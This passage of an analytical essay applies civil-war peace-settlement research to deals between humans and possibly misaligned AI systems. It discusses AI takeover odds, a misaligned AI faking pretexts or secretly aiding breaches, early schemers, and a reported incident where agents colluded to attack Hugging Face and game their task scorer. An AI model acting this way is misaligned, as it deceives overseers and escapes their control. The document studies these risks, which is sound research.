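After a breach of a settlement, either side could reject an investigation run by the other. If an AI analysed the evidence and blamed a government, the government could say that the AI had invented its findings. If humans did the analysis and cleared the government, the AI could object that humans controlled the records. A human team and an AI team could work from the same evidence and check each other, but the humans could check the AI's reasoning only as far as they could follow it.

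OpenAI also had a lot of influence over the inquiry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised the company's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants fuller investigations into whether copies of a model colluded and whether its training had caused the behaviour. These could take weeks or months.

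Even those investigations would cover only misconduct by AIs. A settlement would also need investigators with the power to enter a laboratory or an army base in response to an AI's complaint, and no such body exists.

### Responding without ending the settlement

In the earlier example of 20 independent actors, a settlement that ended at the first breach had less than a 2% chance of lasting a decade. The chance would rise to 13% if the two sides could contain half of all breaches, and to 67% if they could contain nine in ten.

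To contain a breach, the AI would need a response that humans recognised as limited, such as suspending a service, withholding a piece of research or demanding compensation. The parties would do better to agree on a scale of responses beforehand, because they would lack many of the obvious lines that human enemies use to limit wars. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, which would create a border both sides could respect. But territory would also give a misaligned AI a base, so humans might hesitate to offer it.

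Another difficulty is that an AI may make decisions far faster than any human government can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns about automatic retaliation, giving the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system.

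An AI that has bound itself to punish every breach might deter a profit-seeking laboratory, but it might also punish someone over a false alarm. Hammond and colleagues therefore call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". They suggest designing systems that can renegotiate their commitments, and enforcing pauses when a system behaves unusually, as exchanges did by halting trading in the 2010 flash crash.

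A settlement could similarly require a delay between discovering a breach and any serious retaliation. This would suit a missed payment or an arson attack, because it would leave time for an inquiry. It would be dangerous during a banned training run, which would continue during the delay. That case would need a separate rule, such as immediately shutting down the suspect computers but imposing no other penalty until the inquiry finished.

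### When good monitoring makes a breach look deliberate

Kydd and Walter found that attacks do more damage when the signatories look strong, which is a problem for any plan to protect a settlement by monitoring every large cluster of chips.

This could happen with the numbers from the earlier worked example. The AI starts with 0.7 trust in the human signatories, it leaves if its trust falls below 0.5, and untrustworthy signatories let a breach through with probability 0.8. Suppose somebody attempts one breach of each of 100 such settlements, 70 of which have sincere signatories.

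If monitoring is poor and sincere signatories fail to stop half of the attempts, 35 of the 70 sound settlements suffer a breach. The AI's trust falls only to 0.59, so all 35 continue. If monitoring is good and sincere signatories fail to stop only a tenth of the attempts, 7 settlements suffer a breach, but trust falls to 0.23 and all 7 end. Better monitoring therefore prevents 28 breaches but ends 7 settlements that would have survived with worse monitoring.

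The most dangerous level is in between, where sincere signatories fail a third of the time. The AI's trust then drops just below 0.5, and about 23 of the 70 settlements end. Any improvement from there helps, and at a failure rate of 1% fewer than one would end. The example also leaves out the harm the breaches do, which could be enormous if one of them produced a banned rival. It is therefore a poor argument for weak monitoring, and a better one for telling the AI about gaps in the monitoring before anyone exploits them. Governments may be reluctant to do this, since they would get better terms by appearing to be in full control.

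An AI that was very good at attributing breaches would avoid much of this problem. Suppose its investigations cleared 99% of sincere signatories but only 2% of insincere ones. Its trust in those it cleared would rise from 0.23 to about 0.94, and it would rarely end a sound settlement by mistake.

A laboratory that controls what the AI sees could still mislead it with false records. The taxonomy offers some hope, because an AI that does advanced AI research would know the methods for planting false beliefs in AI systems and so have some idea of how hard a given piece of evidence was to fake. Intentions would still be hard to determine. An AI might establish exactly who trained a banned model without learning whether a minister had deliberately avoided asking questions.

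### A breach as a pretext

A misaligned AI might also want an excuse to leave the settlement. It could exaggerate a government's involvement in a breach, or secretly help a laboratory commit one. Colombians still cannot be sure whether the drug charge against Jesús Santrich exposed a breach of the 2016 accord or was a trap. The humans in a settlement could be just as unsure about an AI's accusations.

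Suppose humans think there is a 70% chance that the AI is sincere. After a breach, a sincere AI would conclude that the government was responsible and leave the settlement 20% of the time, while an insincere one would leave 80% of the time. If the AI leaves, humans should lower their estimate that it is sincere to 37%. A sincere AI with good evidence against the government would therefore look insincere unless it could show humans that evidence in a form they could check.

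The parties could agree beforehand on what the AI must show before it suspends the settlement, and on compensation it could claim without leaving. If it skipped these steps, humans would learn something about its motives. But a pretext is useful only to an AI that still needs someone to believe it, perhaps other governments or other AIs, and an AI that could win without help could attack without one.

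### Going ahead without the holdouts

The UN held Cambodia's election without the Khmer Rouge, and a settlement with an AI could perhaps go ahead without some humans, depending on what the holdouts were able to do. A militia that can only cut power cables need not have a veto, but a state that can train a rival to the AI has a veto in practice unless other states can deny it chips or shut down its project. The proposals for doing this are still drafts.

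The wording of the settlement would matter too. If the signatories promised that no human would ever build a rival AI, any outsider who built one would put them in breach. They could instead promise to build none themselves and to act against anyone who did, as Peres asked the PLO for complete effort rather than complete success. An AI might accept such a promise if the outsiders were weak. It would also have to limit any retaliation to the outsiders.

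Some holdouts might join if they were paid. A laboratory that only wanted profit could accept compensation for a model it never trained, but a person who regarded the settlement as surrender probably would not. Paying holdouts also encourages others to hold out, as the UN learned from RENAMO's leader in Mozambique. A company might start a forbidden project to get paid for stopping it. Paying every member the same amount for staying in would reduce this temptation but cost more in total.

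### What quick payments can protect

The AI would need inducements too, and *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, says the infrastructure for such deals does not yet exist. The 2026 taxonomy examines the obstacles, and much of its reasoning about small deals also applies to larger ones.

The barriers to a deal can be sorted into three types: too little to gain from the trade, reasons for the AI to doubt the humans, and reasons for the humans to doubt the AI. Their effects roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any one of them reduces its value to zero. A generous offer can make up for some distrust, provided there is enough to gain from the trade.

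Suppose an AI would help for $90 and humans would pay up to $100, so any price in between suits both. But if each side thinks the other has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the AI needs an offer of $180 and the humans will pay no more than $50, so there is no deal. If the AI had been willing to help for $10, any price from $20 to $50 would still have worked.

The human negotiators may also lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. A company cannot give an AI legal rights, and a government might disapprove of a company that negotiated with a misaligned system. Even everyone alive today, acting together, could not reliably commit the resources of the far future. A government can promise more than a company can, but Colombia's accord shows that the next election can put such promises at risk.

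One way round this is to rely less on later promises. The taxonomy favours prompt payments that the AI can verify and humans cannot take back. Computing time that the AI uses immediately would qualify, but money in a bank account may not, because a court or a government could seize it.

Payments like these defeat spoilers who try to stop or seize future payments. Colombia's new president could close the zone where 99 former fighters had assembled, but he could not have withdrawn a benefit they had already used. The same applies to a bankrupt laboratory, an owner who disowns an old contract, or a militant who attacks the foundation that holds an AI's money.

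Quick payments do not stop a laboratory from training a rival, a state from bombing a data centre or an arsonist from cutting the power to one. Humans also cannot deliver ten years of restraint in advance, but they could divide the settlement into short periods, with the AI cooperating in each one only if humans had kept to the terms in the last. Each side would then lose less from any one breach, unless that breach was decisive.

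Paying early also shifts the risk to the humans, because the AI may take the payment and break its word. In the taxonomy, the most promising deals are therefore those that buy things humans can check at once, such as evidence that a model is misaligned. A promise not to seize power is much harder to check. An AI that cares mainly about the distant future may also have little use for anything it must consume today, while humans would be nervous about giving it lasting influence.

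### Honesty as a source of credibility

Even a quick payment is no use if the AI thinks the offer is fake. Developers routinely test their models in invented situations, so a model that is offered money for admitting it is misaligned has good reason to suspect another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes policies to make real offers easier to believe.

The simplest lesson is that developers should not deceive AIs about deals or run experiments that closely imitate deals. They could still deceive AIs in other tests, such as staged opportunities to seize power. Developers could also choose a string of text and never lie to an AI in a conversation that contained it. They would filter the string out of messages from ordinary users, who might otherwise use it to make their own lies more convincing. Finally, developers could promise to compensate any AI that helped humans to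 its own detriment, especially if someone had deceived it.

Redwood Research wants companies to announce such policies publicly. A company would be embarrassed to break a public promise. The training data of future models would also include many independent discussions of the promise, which would be hard for one company to fake.

A developer could gain a lot by not faking offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives ten offers, of which one is real, eight are the developer's own experiments, and one is a trick by a user. The model should give each offer a 10% chance of being real, so if it would help for a guaranteed $90, it will need an offer of $900. If the developer stops faking offers, the chance rises to 50% and the offer needed falls to $180.

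The developer still has limited power to stop users from tricking its models, and may find it very hard if it lets customers retrain them. Another laboratory could make the problem worse by faking offers to its own AIs. If models elsewhere learned about it, this would weaken honest laboratories' offers without violence, and perhaps without intent. Redwood Research recommends teaching models that users may not be trustworthy, and building a record of kept promises now. It criticises one past experiment in which researchers made no payment after a model confessed, and praises the test in which Claude 3 Opus's $4,000 went to causes of its choice.

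An honesty policy can convince an AI that the people making a promise mean it, but not that their successors will keep it. The policy therefore works better alongside quick payments than in place of them.

### No custodian stands above both sides

A human custodian would belong to one of the two sides and might be too weak to restrain the AI. Humans would have similar doubts about a custodian made up of AI systems. The difficulty of finding a suitable third party may be the most serious gap in the analogy, because the civil-war settlements in Walter's study rarely lasted without one.

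The best reply is that custodians have sometimes worked even when they were parties to the conflict. The British government helped judge Sinn Féin's conduct despite being a party, and the other parties accepted this because they wanted the talks to succeed. A joint commission of humans and AIs might survive for the same reason, although it could easily deadlock over a serious accusation.

Technology might do some of a custodian's work. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent an identifier, so that it can build a reputation, and using cryptography to check how a system was trained without exposing private data. AI agents might also read one another's code to predict what they will do, though nobody has found a practical use for this yet. Most of these tools would help humans check an AI, but an AI could not learn a defence minister's intentions by reading code.

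*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers humans' distrust of the AI and of one another's use of AI. It suggests international agreements, verification and perhaps jointly monitored off-switches. If no government could use the switch without the others noticing, a lone spoiler would find it harder to shut the AI down. The governments could still shut it down by acting together.

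### When a single breach decides everything

A secret AI project might produce something powerful enough to defeat both the AI and the humans who had settled with it, whereas the Omagh bomb hardly changed who would win a war in Northern Ireland. If one breach in ten were decisive in this way, the settlement's chance of lasting a decade would be at most the 67% in the earlier example, however well the two sides handled the other nine.

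However, few actors could commit a decisive breach, and it would take them time. Investigators can't stop a bombing after the bomb has exploded, but a training run may last for months, which could give them time to stop it. The AI would also have as much to fear from a rival as the humans would, so it would have a strong reason to help find one. Arms control offers more guidance than peace processes do for this kind of breach, because preventing it matters more than forgiving it.

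### When power shifts too fast

Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly enough to upset a bargain. He cites research on preventive war suggesting that speed is dangerous in itself, because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or come to terms. Israel, for instance, bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

A fast shift in power could also create new spoilers. A government might be content with a settlement while it could still defend itself, then attack when it expected to be helpless within two years, even though its aims had not changed. Greenhill and Major's argument about opportunity fits this case well. A custodian who looked only at the government's past loyalty would miss the danger.

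Gradual shifts in power are easier to manage than sudden ones. Goldstein notes Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting a bargain as long as power shifts continuously, and that a rising power may be less inclined to demand new terms if it profits from the existing relationship. Frequent reviews of the settlement could therefore help, as could Goldstein's cap on AI capabilities if every developer kept to it.

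### When the AI needs no deal

A far stronger AI might have no reason to bargain. One possible reply is that it would still depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) cites Samuel Butler's suggestion, more than 150 years ago, that machines might treat humans kindly because their own existence would depend on ours. The paper models AI systems that spread by something like natural selection. An AI that helps humans reproduces less in the short term, but humans can in return repair systems after failures and give more resources to those whose behaviour they like. Both can benefit, even if the AIs never reason about human welfare or choose to cooperate.

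This reply fails once AIs can repair themselves and build their own hardware, because humans would then have much less to offer in return. A very powerful AI seems likely to reach that point.

Forethought's proposal to make AIs averse to risk has a similar limit. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root, and a successful takeover would give it everything and a failed one nothing. If its chance of success is 50%, it will settle for a guaranteed 25% of all resources. At a 90% chance it needs 81%, and at 99% it needs 98%. Risk aversion therefore greatly reduces what the AI will settle for when the outcome is in doubt, but hardly at all when the AI is nearly sure to win. Redwood Research points out that a company could not pay an AI anything close to 80% of all future resources for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

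A bargain therefore has to come earlier. In its work on early schemers, Redwood Research imagines a model in 2028 that would seize power if it could but recognizes that it is not yet capable enough. Honest deals with such AIs might help humans prevent a later system from becoming unbeatable. The lessons of peace processes are most useful while an AI can do serious harm but cannot count on victory.

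### Could the AI's side split too?

The AI may have factions of its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy of the same model with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. Redwood Research doubts that one copy would always be happy for another to represent it. How much this matters depends on the bargain. According to the taxonomy, a single copy can provide evidence of misalignment, but a promise not to take over holds only if nearly every copy that could do serious damage keeps it for a long time.

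*How to Count AIs* describes a corporation run by AIs that could keep some order among them. The AI in charge would have a strong incentive to give broad powers only to systems it was confident shared its goals. It could give others narrow tasks and let them spend a little of the corporation's money as they wished. Goldstein imagines AIs going further and paying for their own police to protect them from rogue humans and AIs. Either arrangement would give humans someone to sign a settlement with, and AIs would do some of the work of policing other AIs. It would also make the AI side more powerful, and after a breach humans would be slower to believe that the AI side could not control its members.

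The participation figures from the attack on Hugging Face are weak evidence about whether AIs would form factions or stay united. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board joined the attack, but Wijk and colleagues explain that those 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board at the time, so the other 500 were not necessarily dissenters. Most of the agents also shared the goal of tricking the program that scored their tasks. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that one internal model was the main participant and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The agents also had no settlement to keep or break.

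Successor models are a more obvious source of division among AIs. An early model may have no more in common with its successor than with humans, and the successor would have made no promises to anyone. The successor could also offer the early model a better deal than humans had. If humans train the successor after agreeing not to, they have broken the settlement themselves. If the settlement allows them to train it, they would need a new agreement with it before it became strong enough to ignore the old one.

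Rival systems from different developers could also fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests that if there were two misaligned AIs, one might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Humans might try to play the AIs against each other. That could give them more time, but Rudloff and Findley's warning about governments that divide their enemies would apply too. An AI that had made peace with humans could still go to war with one that had not, and humans would be living among the data centres that both sides wanted to destroy.
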